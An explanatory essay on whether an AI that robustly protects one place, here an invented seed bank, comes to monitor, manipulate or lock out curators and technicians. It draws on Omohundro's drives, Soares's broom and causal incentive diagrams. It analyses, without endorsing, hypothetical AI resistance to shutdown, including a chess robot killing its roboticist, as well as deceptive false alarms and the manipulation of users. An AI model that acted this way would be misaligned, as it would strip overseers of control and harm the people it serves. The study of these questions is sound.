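# Whether protecting a place robustly leads an AI to control the people allowed inside it

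## The protector, the protected region and the people allowed in

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can have the job of keeping one bounded region in a certain condition, such as keeping a vault shut, a building safe or a server running. A *local protector* is any system whose only target is the condition of one such region. Walls, locks and passwords keep out people who have no business there, but not the people who work in the region or look after the protector itself. These people can also spoil the region's condition, by mistake or through a decision they were entitled to make.

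Suppose an AI runs a seed bank, a cold store for crop seeds. It operates the chillers, doors, alarms and a few repair machines. Curators enter to deposit and withdraw seeds, and technicians service the chillers and update the AI. The AI's one target is that the seeds stay cold and alive. A burglar could ruin them, but so could a curator who leaves the inner door ajar on a Friday evening or a technician who loads a faulty update. Does protecting the seeds robustly therefore lead the AI to watch the curators, talk them out of things or lock them out? Does it also lead the AI to resist the technicians who come to change it?

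The bank is invented, but real genebanks face the same predicament. According to the Crop Trust's page *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, more than 850 genebanks conserve the world's crop diversity, and one malfunctioning freezer can put decades of their work at risk. The vault, in the Arctic, holds backup copies of their seeds. Depositors keep ownership of their boxes, and only the institution that deposited a box may withdraw it, so the vault cannot make itself safe by turning depositors away.

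People with a right of entry can also cause harm without malice. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, an American university, had sued a cleaning company for $1 million. According to the suit, a cleaner from the company switched off the circuit breaker for a laboratory freezer in September 2020, destroying more than 20 years of cell cultures and other specimens. The freezer door carried a notice that the unit was beeping because it was under repair, with a request not to move or unplug it.

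### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), published on the forum LessWrong, describes systems that return to a condition after something upsets them. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of configurations (the *target set*) from anywhere in a larger set (the *basin of attraction*), and that keeps doing so despite perturbations along the way. A plainer word for a perturbation is a *disturbance*, meaning any event that pushes the region or the protector away from the target set, whether or not anyone meant harm.

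Flint's simplest physical example is a ball in a valley. The bottom of the valley is the target set, and the basin contains every position from which the ball rolls down to it. The ball still reaches the bottom if it is nudged on the way, but not if it is reshaped into a cube. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. A barrier across the slope would stop the ball if the robot weren't there, but a capable robot lifts the ball over it. The valley with the robot is therefore more *robust*, by which Flint means that it can withstand more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones, and still move toward the target set.

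The robot also adds weaknesses that the valley alone didn't have. Someone can cut its wires, or reverse the sign of a few calculations in its code so that it works just as capably to put the ball at the highest point. Using an AI to run the seed bank involves the same trade-off. A plain thermostat and chiller can bring the store back to −18°C after a visitor opens the door, but they can't deal with a burnt-out compressor, whereas the AI can switch to a spare. But if the AI's target is set to +18°C instead of −18°C, it will work just as capably to keep the seeds warm.

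This definition doesn't refer to minds or desires. Flint applies it to a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it still converges on the right answer. A tree also qualifies, since it can sprout again after being cut at the trunk, although no single part of it does the optimizing. Likewise, calling the seed bank's AI a protector is a claim about the state the store ends up in after a disturbance, which an inspector could check by opening a door and watching the thermometer.

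A barrier by itself does not pass this check. Flint gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does nothing to bring back a molecule that has got out, so its basin is no larger than its target set. The seed bank's outer wall likewise stops most burglars but doesn't help with recovery once one is inside, so recovery has to come from the AI or the staff. People can be part of how a system recovers, as in Flint's example of a building crew who arrive in the morning and put back the walls that someone removed overnight. Similarly, a technician who hears a chiller rattle and fixes it is helping to protect the seeds.

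An AI that protects one place will still have effects outside it. Daniel C (2025), in *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, points out that an agent can narrow the possible states of a subsystem but not of the whole closed system, because the second law of thermodynamics does not let total entropy (roughly, disorder) fall. To narrow the subsystem's states, the agent has to expel heat into the surroundings, fill its own memory with records, or use information it already has about the subsystem. The seed bank's chillers, for example, warm the air outside. This implies nothing about people, but it does mean that giving the AI a local target does not limit where it acts.

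The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy won a prize in LessWrong's *2020 Review*, a retrospective on the forum's posts, for a critical review of Flint's essay. Kosoy argues in part that the definition restates a standard idea from dynamical systems theory, the *attractor*, which is a set of states toward which a system tends from many starting points. Kosoy adds that the words "despite perturbations" are redundant, since a system that is pushed but stays inside its basin will, by definition, still reach the target. Flint had acknowledged the similarity to attractors, so this is mostly a dispute about novelty.

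Kosoy's complaint that the definition omits learning matters more for the seed bank. Kosoy defines agency as optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer toward its goal in a whole class of worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. A definition without learning puts an AI in the same category as a pandemic or runaway global warming, even though these call for very different remedies. A thermostat and a learning AI can both hold a store at −18°C, and both fit Flint's definition, but only the AI can discover that one curator accounts for most of the open doors, or that a certain wording clears the room faster. The definition is therefore enough to describe what protecting the seeds consists in, but not to predict which means a protector will find.

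### Robust against what?

The word "robust" has no definite meaning until someone lists the disturbances. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) require anyone who calls something robust to specify the system, which of its properties should hold steady, against which disturbances, and how to measure whether they do. A system can be robust to some disturbances and fragile to others. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) gives the example of asking whether bacteria are robust, which nobody can answer without specifying the same four things.

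Most of the blanks are easy to fill for the seed bank. The system is the store with its AI, the property is that the seeds are alive, and the measure is the chance of losing them in a given year. The set of disturbances is harder to specify, because an AI that is robust to burglars may be unable to protect the seeds from curators.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a paper on artificial general intelligence, puts the requirement as an inequality. Draw a task τ at random, score the system's performance Π on it, and score it again after a disturbance Δ. The system is robust if

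P( Π(Δ(τ)) ≥ Π(τ) − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the drop in score that one will accept, and δ is the share of cases in which one will accept a larger drop. The paper goes on to a theorem of impossibility: if even one disturbance on the list causes a larger drop with any positive probability, the guarantee fails. The proof works only when δ is zero, because its last step needs 1 to be no greater than 1 − δ. With a tolerance above zero, the guarantee survives as long as the bad cases have a total probability of δ or less. The paper's corollary stands all the same. A claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies both the family of disturbances and the probabilities of the cases it covers.

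### The insiders and the numbers

The seed bank's list of disturbances has to include people. An *insider* is a person or agent with legitimate access to the region or the protector. Everyone else is an *outsider* and may be excluded by a wall. Curators are *occupants*, insiders who act in the region and so change its condition. They carry seeds out, let warm air in and put boxes back on the wrong shelf. Technicians are *maintainers*, insiders entitled to repair, reset, update or switch off the protector. One person can be both an occupant and a maintainer, as when a technician props the vault door open while servicing a chiller.

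The distinction matters because protectors tend to cope with occupants better than with maintainers. In another of Flint's examples, a robot that moves a vase can handle a wide variety of changes to the vase and its surroundings, but many small changes to the robot itself will leave it inert. Occupants make changes of the first kind, such as shifting the vase, while maintainers open up the robot. Even a rightful shutdown counts as a disturbance relative to the target set.

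Spare parts offer only limited help with this. Alderson and Doyle recall the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, when a software fault crashed the main flight computer just after launch. The backup had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. A technician who loads one faulty update onto both the AI and its spare would cause the same kind of failure.

To make the comparison between insiders and outsiders exact, the seed bank needs numbers. All of them are invented.

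| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Authorized entries a year, by curators and technicians together | 1,000 |
| Share of entries that cause a dangerous fault | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of those faults that the AI repairs in time | 99% |
| Break-in attempts a year | 2 |
| Share of attempts that the wall lets through | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of successful break-ins that end in loss | all |
| Highest yearly chance of loss that the owners accept | 0.1% |

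A dangerous fault is one that will destroy the collection unless the AI repairs it in time. On average, one entry a year causes such a fault. Entries and break-in attempts are independent. At rates this low, the expected number of losses in a year is almost the same as the chance of at least one, so either can be used. The owners' 0.1% corresponds to δ, because they want the bank to be very safe but don't require it to be perfectly safe.

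### Four ways to respond to an insider

Suppose a curator has left the inner door ajar. The AI could have been *monitoring* the curator, which means gathering information about what insiders do, for example with a camera or a log of who entered and when. It could try *persuading* the curator, which means influencing the curator's choice without taking it away. A warning on a screen is persuasion, and so was the notice on the Rensselaer freezer, which did not save the specimens. It could also use *controlling*, which means removing people's options or overriding their choices, for example by revoking the curator's badge, refusing a withdrawal or delaying a technician's update.

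The AI could instead *repair* the damage by closing the door once the curator has gone and running the spare chiller until the store is cold again. Monitoring, persuading and controlling all act on the insider, whereas repair acts on the region, so the AI needs to know that the store is warming but not who let the warmth in.

Nobody has found a clear line between persuasion and control. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews attempts in AI-safety research to separate good counsel from manipulation and finds none that solves the problem, partly because even a true fact can change what a person wants. One proposal, which borrows Flint's idea of optimization, allows the AI to give a person relevant information but not to steer toward any particular decision. By that test, an AI that only displays the store's temperature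 is informing the curator, while an AI that tries one message after another until the curator gives up a planned withdrawal has made the curator's decision part of its target set.

Byrnes sees merit in this proposal but rejects it, arguing that nobody can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. This is a good objection for the AI Byrnes has in mind, which would mainly make important discoveries and explain them to people. It has less force for a local protector, which mostly sends messages like "the inner door is open", so the test remains usable there. Deception is easier to classify. If the AI sounds a false fire alarm to empty the vault, it has determined what the curators do, so the alarm counts as control.

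People who accept all of this can still disagree about what a robust protector will do. One view is that robust protection pushes the AI toward monitoring, persuading and controlling the curators and technicians, because their mistakes and decisions are among the disturbances it has to withstand. Another is that it need not, because an AI that repairs damage well enough can leave the people alone. The third is that the answer depends on how the owners define the target. They could define it as "the seeds stay cold" or as "the seeds stay cold in a bank where curators come and go freely and technicians can switch the AI off".

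## Why insiders are a different problem from outside threats

Guards, fences and alarms protect a place from outsiders in three steps. A sensor detects the intruder, barriers delay them, and a response force arrives before they reach the target. The delay remaining after detection must be longer than the response time. Suppose a burglar sets off an alarm at the seed bank's fence. The inner door takes ten minutes to break and the police arrive in six, so the seeds are safe. If the only alarm is inside the vault, it sounds after the burglar has broken through the door, so the door no longer gives the police time to arrive. Designers therefore put sensors far from the target and barriers close to it.

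None of this stops a curator with a badge. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments on protecting nuclear sites. Its *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020) attributes the difference to three advantages insiders may have: access to the place, authority over what happens there, and knowledge of how its defenses work. An insider doesn't need all three to pose a threat. For example, a manager at headquarters who can rarely enter the site may still have the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order.

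Detection fails because perimeter sensors register break-ins, and an insider doesn't break in. Delay fails because locks don't slow down someone with the key. An insider can also wait for the best moment, or spread a theft over months in amounts too small for the instruments to detect. Response fails because responders don't know whom to stop. The IAEA points out that an insider's malicious act may consist of several acts at different times and places, so an insider who isn't identified when an act is detected is hard to pick out from colleagues later. The responders are insiders too, and the agency advises sites to plan for the possibility that one of them is the adversary.

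The record of nuclear theft fits this account. Nuclear security researchers Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, the material disappeared from bulk stocks without anyone noticing, which they take as a sign that insiders were involved there too. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years.

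A strong perimeter stops most outsiders, so insiders will commit most of the thefts that still happen, however few there are. A high share of insider thefts therefore doesn't mean that nuclear workers are unusually dishonest, or that any given insider is likely to steal.

### Sorting people by place, conduct or intention

A wall separates people by location, so it works without anyone knowing who is outside or what they intend. Once people are allowed in, their location no longer distinguishes the harmless from the harmful. To prevent harm from insiders, a protector has to tell them apart by their actions or intentions, which requires information about them.

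Insiders remain a problem even when each of them has less access. The IAEA recommends dividing up areas, duties, working hours and information so that no single insider is likely to have enough of them to complete a malicious act. At the seed bank, a curator who looks after wheat doesn't need a key to the rice room. But someone has to be able to enter the wheat room, and the AI faces the same difficulty with that person.

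Conduct is easier to observe than intention, but it can be ambiguous. A curator carrying out a box at the depositor's request looks the same as one stealing it. The AI can tell the two apart by checking for a record of the request, without knowing anything about the curator's character. When no record helps, institutions tend to rely on crude signs of intention.

In 1984, after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists brought death threats against the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, her security staff reorganized to stop an attack from outside. Some officials also wanted to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, saying that she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. Two Sikh guards then killed her, one of them a long-standing personal favorite. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security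 professionals for purely political reasons. Moving the Sikh guards would have kept both killers at a distance, along with every loyal Sikh in the unit. A protector judged only by whether the prime minister survives has no reason to count the exclusion of loyal guards as a harm.

### Malice, error and legitimate decisions

Security guidance is mostly about malice. The IAEA defines an insider as someone with authorized access who could commit or facilitate a criminal or intentional unauthorized act. It recognizes "unwitting" insiders, but only those whom an adversary exploits, for example by getting them to click a malicious link. The cleaner accused of switching off the freezer at Rensselaer would not qualify, because no adversary was involved.

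Bunn and Sagan criticized an earlier edition of the guidance for this emphasis. One of their counterexamples is Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to show that it needed better security, in the hope of a reward. They also quote a security expert's view that careless and complacent staff are a greater threat than malicious ones. This is only an opinion, but one would expect the same at a seed bank, where few people have anything to gain from dead seeds.

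Error and malice need different remedies because a malicious insider adapts. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia from inside the FBI, searched the bureau's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him. A self-closing door reliably corrects the mistake of a curator who leaves it ajar, because the curator isn't trying to get around it.

Some of the events that push the seed bank away from its target are legitimate. A curator might send the last packet of a rare barley to a breeder who will plant it. A technician might shut the AI down for an hour to install an update. Under the IAEA's approach, neither person is a threat, because a threat involves breaking the facility's written rules about who may remove material and when. A local protector's target contains only configurations of the store and no such rules, so the packet is equally gone whether a depositor asked for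 it or a thief took it. The AI could know that the withdrawal was lawful and still count it as damage.

### How much of the risk comes from insiders

With the seed bank's numbers, the expected losses per year are:

Insiders: 1,000 entries × 0.001 faults per entry × 0.01 unrepaired = 0.01

Outsiders: 2 attempts × 0.0001 successes per attempt = 0.0002

Insiders account for 50 times as many losses as outsiders, or one a century compared with one every 5,000 years. The total of 0.0102 losses a year is about ten times the 0.001 that the owners accept. A perfect wall would reduce it only to 0.01. To meet the owners' limit with the present wall, the AI has to cut losses from insiders by 92%, to 0.0008 a year.

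The result would be different for a bank with few visitors and many burglars. In the current example, the wall would have to let through one break-in attempt in 200, fifty times as many as it does now, before outsiders mattered as much as insiders. Much of the gap comes from the number of visits, 500 for every attempted break-in, and any busy building has a similar ratio.

The 99% repair rate is more realistic for accidents than for sabotage. The IAEA warns that insiders can choose the most vulnerable target, and it suggests storing spare parts away from the installed equipment so that one person cannot easily destroy both. Someone who meant to ruin the seeds would disable the spare chiller first. If even a few of the faults were deliberate, the insiders' share would be higher than 0.01.

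### An alarm for faulty entries

Suppose the owners give the AI an alarm based on conduct. It flags 95% of the entries that will cause a dangerous fault and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. A year's entries then divide as follows.

| Entries | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Sound | 19.98 | 979.02 | 999 |
| All | 20.93 | 979.07 | 1,000 |

The alarm produces about 21 flags a year, of which about 1 is right. The chance that a flagged entry is faulty is 0.95 ÷ 20.93, or 4.5%. The alarm is good by ordinary standards, but faults are so rare that the 2% of sound entries it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of faulty entries it catches. For half the flags to be right, the alarm could wrongly flag only about one sound entry in 1,000.

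An alarm for malicious entries would do much worse. If one entry in 100,000 were malicious and the alarm were equally accurate, the bank would have one malicious entry and about 2,000 false alarms in a century.

The same arithmetic applies to the warning signs that investigators find after an attack. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems. Supervisors or coworkers had been worried about 97% of them beforehand, and 92% of the attacks followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, a dispute or a demotion. These percentages correspond to the alarm's 95%. A manager deciding what to do about a disgruntled employee needs to know instead what share of disgruntled employees go on to commit sabotage, which cannot be calculated from a study of saboteurs alone.

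How much the false flags matter depends on what the AI does with them. If a flag only makes the AI check that the door is shut, the false flags add 20 checks a year, and the curators may never notice. If the AI stops everyone it flags, it turns away about 20 people a year who were doing nothing wrong. But stopping them does protect the seeds. Only 0.05 faulty entries a year would get past the alarm, and the AI would fail to repair 1 in 100 of those, so insiders would cause 0.0005 losses a year. Adding the outsiders' 0.0002 gives 0.0007, which is within the owners' limit.

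False alarms also wear people out. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, and had time to hammer on the wall of the storage building. They had set off several sensors on the way. Bunn and Sagan write that a new detection system was producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras used to check alarms had been out of order for months, and the guards had apparently grown sick of investigating. People who receive an AI's warnings will also tire of false alarms, even if the AI does not.

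### How human institutions handle insiders

Nuclear sites already monitor, persuade and control their own staff. The IAEA recommends checking applicants' identity, documents and trustworthiness before hiring them, and repeating the trustworthiness checks during employment. Assessors may look for debts, grievances, addictions or anything else that might make someone steal or give in to blackmail, drawing on criminal, financial and medical records, social networks and colleagues' observations. If an employee's circumstances change, managers may restrict their access until a new assessment. People without clearance, including temporary repair staff, enter sensitive areas only with an escort.

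A site may apply the two-person rule where the material is most dangerous, so that nobody works alone. Both people must be able to see each other and the material clearly, and have enough training to recognize a wrong procedure. The IAEA advises managers to rotate the pairs, since old friends stop checking each other. The rule helps catch mistakes as well as deliberate wrongdoing. At the seed bank, a second curator might notice the open door on a Friday evening, though every visit would then take two people's time.

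All of these measures have failed at some point. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow. Two managers had to act together to open the vault of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, so in 2004 thieves took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% of the crimes were conspiracies among insiders, and guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Every extra guard is another insider, and so is the seed bank's AI, which has more access, authority and knowledge than any curator.

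Human institutions also fail to act on information they already have. The US Army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan defended suicide bombers to colleagues over several years before he shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. His formal evaluations were all positive, partly because the army was short of middle-grade officers and raters were under pressure not to cause trouble by giving poor marks. Nobody started proceedings to remove him, partly because the process was slow and cumbersome. Two offices of a counterterrorism task force each believed that the other was following his emails. A single AI with access to every record would be less prone to such failures. This makes close monitoring by an AI more useful than monitoring by a bureaucracy, and so more tempting for the owners of a valuable place.

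The IAEA limits these measures for reasons other than security. It acknowledges that national law may restrict vetting, and it says that protective measures should not harm a facility's operations or safety. It also recommends gentler means, such as good working conditions, recognition for staff and help for employees in difficulty. Bunn and Sagan likewise favor effective complaint procedures and fewer pointless rules, because employees tend to ignore rules that seem senseless. An AI whose target covers only the seeds might adopt the gentler means if they worked, but it would have no reason of its own to observe the limits.

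### What monitoring does to conduct

Research on whether monitored employees behave better gives conflicting answers. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It reports the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

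| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Monitored employees showed slightly more counterproductive behavior, such as rule-breaking, wasting resources and mistreating colleagues, but the correlation was 0.09, which means that monitoring accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Employees in the 11 samples (2,815 people) reported on their own behavior or their coworkers'. Only one sample came from a laboratory. In the field studies, researchers rarely decided who would be monitored, so some of the correlation may arise because employers install cameras where staff already break rules. The effect also varies considerably between settings,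 since the estimated standard deviation of the true effects is 0.16, larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in nearly three out of ten settings.

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes an experiment that gives stronger evidence that monitoring can cause rule-breaking. Chase Thiel and colleagues gave 200 American employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. In a separate survey of more than 100 employees, those who were monitored at work were also more likely to report stealing equipment and working slowly on purpose. The researchers argue that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct, and that fair treatment weakens the effect. *Surveilling Employees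 Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two later studies in which deviant behavior rose and performance fell when supervisors used monitoring to control people rather than to give them feedback that helped them develop.

The best evidence on the other side comes from restaurants. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that installed software to detect employee theft. Because the restaurants adopted it at different dates, the researchers could compare changes at those that had just installed it with changes over the same period at those that had not. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because existing workers changed their behavior, not because the firms replaced them. Revenue rose by about 7%, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*. The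 study has the considerable advantage of measuring theft from sales data instead of asking people about it.

The two sets of findings are compatible if monitoring works best on a specific act that a machine can recognize. The restaurant software was designed to detect particular kinds of theft, whereas most of the studies in the meta-analysis concerned monitoring of people's work in general. Siegel and colleagues left out a group of hospital studies on electronic monitoring of hand-washing because it is a single, well-defined behavior. Closing a vault door is similarly specific. An AI that logs the door may therefore improve the curators' conduct, while one that monitors them all day could cause resentment and more mistakes. No study has tested this on seed banks, and the explanation is an inference from quite different workplaces.

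Even a small effect of monitoring on insiders would matter. If it made curators and technicians 10% more likely to cause a dangerous fault, expected yearly losses would rise by 0.001, which is five times the total risk from outsiders. If it made them 10% less likely to cause one, expected losses would fall by the same amount.

### Keeping insiders out

The AI could do without cameras and assessments of anyone's character by admitting fewer people. At the present rates of fault and repair, each entry adds 0.00001 to the expected losses, so the bank would meet the owners' limit with 80 entries a year instead of 1,000. But it would turn away more than nine visits in ten, most of them by people depositing or collecting the seeds that the bank exists to store and supply.

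Institutions usually try to limit what insiders may touch before they limit who may come in. After the story of the ruined Rensselaer freezer circulated, the University of Tennessee Health Science Center told its staff to leave laboratory equipment alone when it sounds an alarm, unless they have specific authorization, and to call the person responsible, whose name is on a placard at the laboratory's entrance. This advice doesn't restrict who may enter, but it depends on people following it, and the notice on the Rensselaer freezer had carried much the same instructions.

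Shutting out the technicians would eventually harm the seeds too. The AI's 99% repair rate depends on working spare chillers, which the technicians maintain. An AI that barred them would see fewer faulty entries at first, and the harm might not appear until a compressor burned out and the spare failed to start.

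## The view that robust protection leads to controlling insiders

An AI that locked out its technicians would eventually lose its chillers, but it could influence insiders in less self-defeating ways. People who expect robust protection to lead to control argue that influencing insiders helps keep the seeds alive, and that a capable AI will do whatever helps unless something in its design prevents it. They don't assume the AI is malicious or disobedient.

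### Omohundro's drives

The general form of the argument comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that an AI with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain "drives". A drive in this sense is a tendency that will be present unless the designers explicitly counteract it.

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the robot should try to stay on because it can't play chess while it is off. Omohundro (2013) writes in *Rational agents have universal drives* that if the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it will acquire the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently, since a utility function that counts only chess gives no negative weight to murder.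 Omohundro also expects such systems to get resources from others through trade, manipulation, theft or worse, and to gather information by spying or through better sensors.

The roboticist is an insider, with legitimate access to the plug. But people matter to the chess robot only because they can interfere with it or have something it can use. The curators also handle the seeds that the AI has to keep alive, so the AI has a reason to influence the curators even if nobody goes near its plug. The argument therefore applies more directly to a local protector than to Omohundro's robot.

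In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro uses the expected utility theorem from economics to argue that an AI would pursue its goal single-mindedly. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number according to how desirable it is, and expected utility is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. The theorem implies that an agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to find such inconsistencies in itself and remove them.

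This gives some reason to expect consistent preferences, but it doesn't determine what they are about. An AI that values both living seeds and the curators' freedom can be just as consistent as one that values only the seeds. Omohundro accepts this, and recommends adding "prosocial" terms to the utility function and creating laws to restrain AI systems. The warning is about systems without such terms. A local protector lacks them by definition, because its only target is the condition of its region.

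### The broom and the cauldron

A modest goal can also lead to extreme behavior. Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated this in a talk at Google with a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia*. In the published transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Mickey Mouse programs a broom to fill a cauldron. The broom's score is

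U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

The program estimates the expected score of each available action and chooses one with a relatively high estimate. The broom keeps fetching water after the cauldron looks full, even though it gets nothing for extra water, because it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the probability at 99.9% and has resources to spare, it will use them to push the probability a little higher. The cauldron might have a leak, for example, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

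Mickey also cares about things the score leaves out. Soares imagines a fuller score that subtracts 10 for a flooded workshop and 1,000,000 for a death. Without those terms, the broom floods the workshop by following its program as written.

The seed bank's AI could have a similar score of 1 if the seeds are alive at the end of the year and 0 if not. The owners are satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, but an AI that maximizes its expected score would keep trying to raise that chance. Even if the risk of failure were down to the 0.1% the owners accept, people with badges would account for four fifths of it, so the AI could gain most by reducing the risk they pose.

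The AI would also have no reason to keep the bank open for its own sake. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often push the others to extreme values. The AI's objective includes the survival of the seeds but not the number of visits, whose extreme value is zero.

### The argument in steps

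Applied to the seed bank, the argument runs as follows.

1. What insiders do affects whether the seeds survive.
2. What the AI does can affect what insiders do.
3. Some ways of influencing insiders raise the chance that the seeds survive.
4. The AI chooses whatever raises this chance the most, and never treats the chance as high enough.
5. The AI considers actions that work through people, as well as actions on the chillers and doors.
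6. Nothing in the AI's target counts against influencing insiders, and leaving them alone would not protect the seeds equally well.
7. Therefore the AI will influence insiders.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to deny. Insiders cause about one dangerous fault a year, and a well-timed warning could prevent some of these faults. The argument depends mostly on steps 4 to 6, and whether each of those holds depends on the AI's design and abilities.

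Step 4 describes a maximizer such as the broom. A less demanding AI might stop as soon as it met the owners' limit. That would prevent the endless search for tiny improvements, but the AI would still have a reason to influence insiders. The bank's expected losses are about ten times the limit, so even an AI that aims only for 99.9% would have to cut them by about 90%.

Step 5 is the weakest point in the chess example. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post, attributes to Omohundro the claim that for existing kinds of AI system, the goal always justifies the means. An ordinary chess program is a good counterexample, because it searches only through legal moves, and stopping the roboticist isn't one. Soares likewise mentions limiting a system to a list of permitted domains. Omohundro doubts that such restrictions can hold back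 a capable system, and predicts that it will treat a barrier against modifying itself as one more problem to solve.

The seed bank's AI can influence the curators without breaking through any barrier, because its owners gave it doors, alarms and a warning screen, all of which affect what people do. To use the screen well, it has to predict how a curator will react to a message, so its search includes the curators' behavior from the first day.

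Step 6 can fail if the AI can repair damage so well that influencing people adds nothing, or if the owners give it an objective that removes the incentive to influence them. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for the second case, since it applies only where nobody has counteracted the tendency. Omohundro argued mainly from examples, and later theorems on power-seeking specified conditions under which such tendencies arise.

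### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turned the idea of influencing something as a means to an end into a formal property. They represent an agent's situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. One variable is the agent's decision D, and one or more represent its utility U. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on another variable X if, for every optimal policy,

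E[ U(X_d) | pa ] ≠ E[ U | pa ]

Here E is the expected value under the optimal policy, and pa is what the agent observes before it decides. The right-hand side is the agent's expected utility. The left-hand side is its expected utility if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the decision's other effects stayed the same. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence over X affects its utility.

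Suppose a curator has left the inner door open and the seeds will die unless somebody acts. A warning gets the curator to close the door nine times out of ten, whereas without one the curator never does. If the door stays open, the AI repairs the damage in time in 99% of cases. The AI can either warn the curator or stay silent, and warning is the better policy:

Curator responds to the warning: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999

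Curator behaves as if there had been no warning: 0.99

These are the chances that the seeds survive. They differ, so the AI has an instrumental control incentive on the curator's behavior. If the AI could repair every fault, both chances would be 1 and it would not have this incentive.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a criterion that needs only the diagram. A diagram is compatible with an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. At the seed bank there is such a chain:

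protector's action → insider's behavior → state of the region → utility

When the AI runs a spare chiller, it affects the state of the region directly, not through an insider.

The link from the action to the insider's behavior matters because agents can't influence everything they would like to change. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that an older definition gave a chess-playing AI an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if the AI had no way to do so. Their example is a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer can have a control incentive on attendance. Illness also reduces attendance, but the lecturer has no control incentive on it because the decision doesn't affect who falls ill. Likewise, the seed bank's AI would benefit from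 a cool summer but has no control incentive on the weather, which it can't affect.

The definition also leaves out mere side effects. If the AI's repair machines irritate the curators but the irritation doesn't affect the seeds, the AI has no instrumental control incentive on the curators' mood.

In the example from Everitt and colleagues that most resembles the curators' situation, an algorithm recommends posts to a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. Its designers want the posts to suit the user's interests, but they don't want the algorithm to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. Because the posts affect the user's opinions, and those opinions affect what the user clicks on, the algorithm can have a control incentive on the opinions. The researchers suggest that emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case the algorithm could get more clicks by showing posts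 that arouse strong emotions.

The algorithm could manipulate the user even though nobody told it to, because its actions affect its score through the user's mind. Similarly, the AI's actions affect the seeds through the curator's behavior.

### What a diagram cannot establish

The diagram alone doesn't show that the AI will try to control the curators. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never establish one. An arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. If every curator ignores the warning screen, the AI's message has no effect on their behavior, even though the diagram still has an arrow from the message to the behavior.

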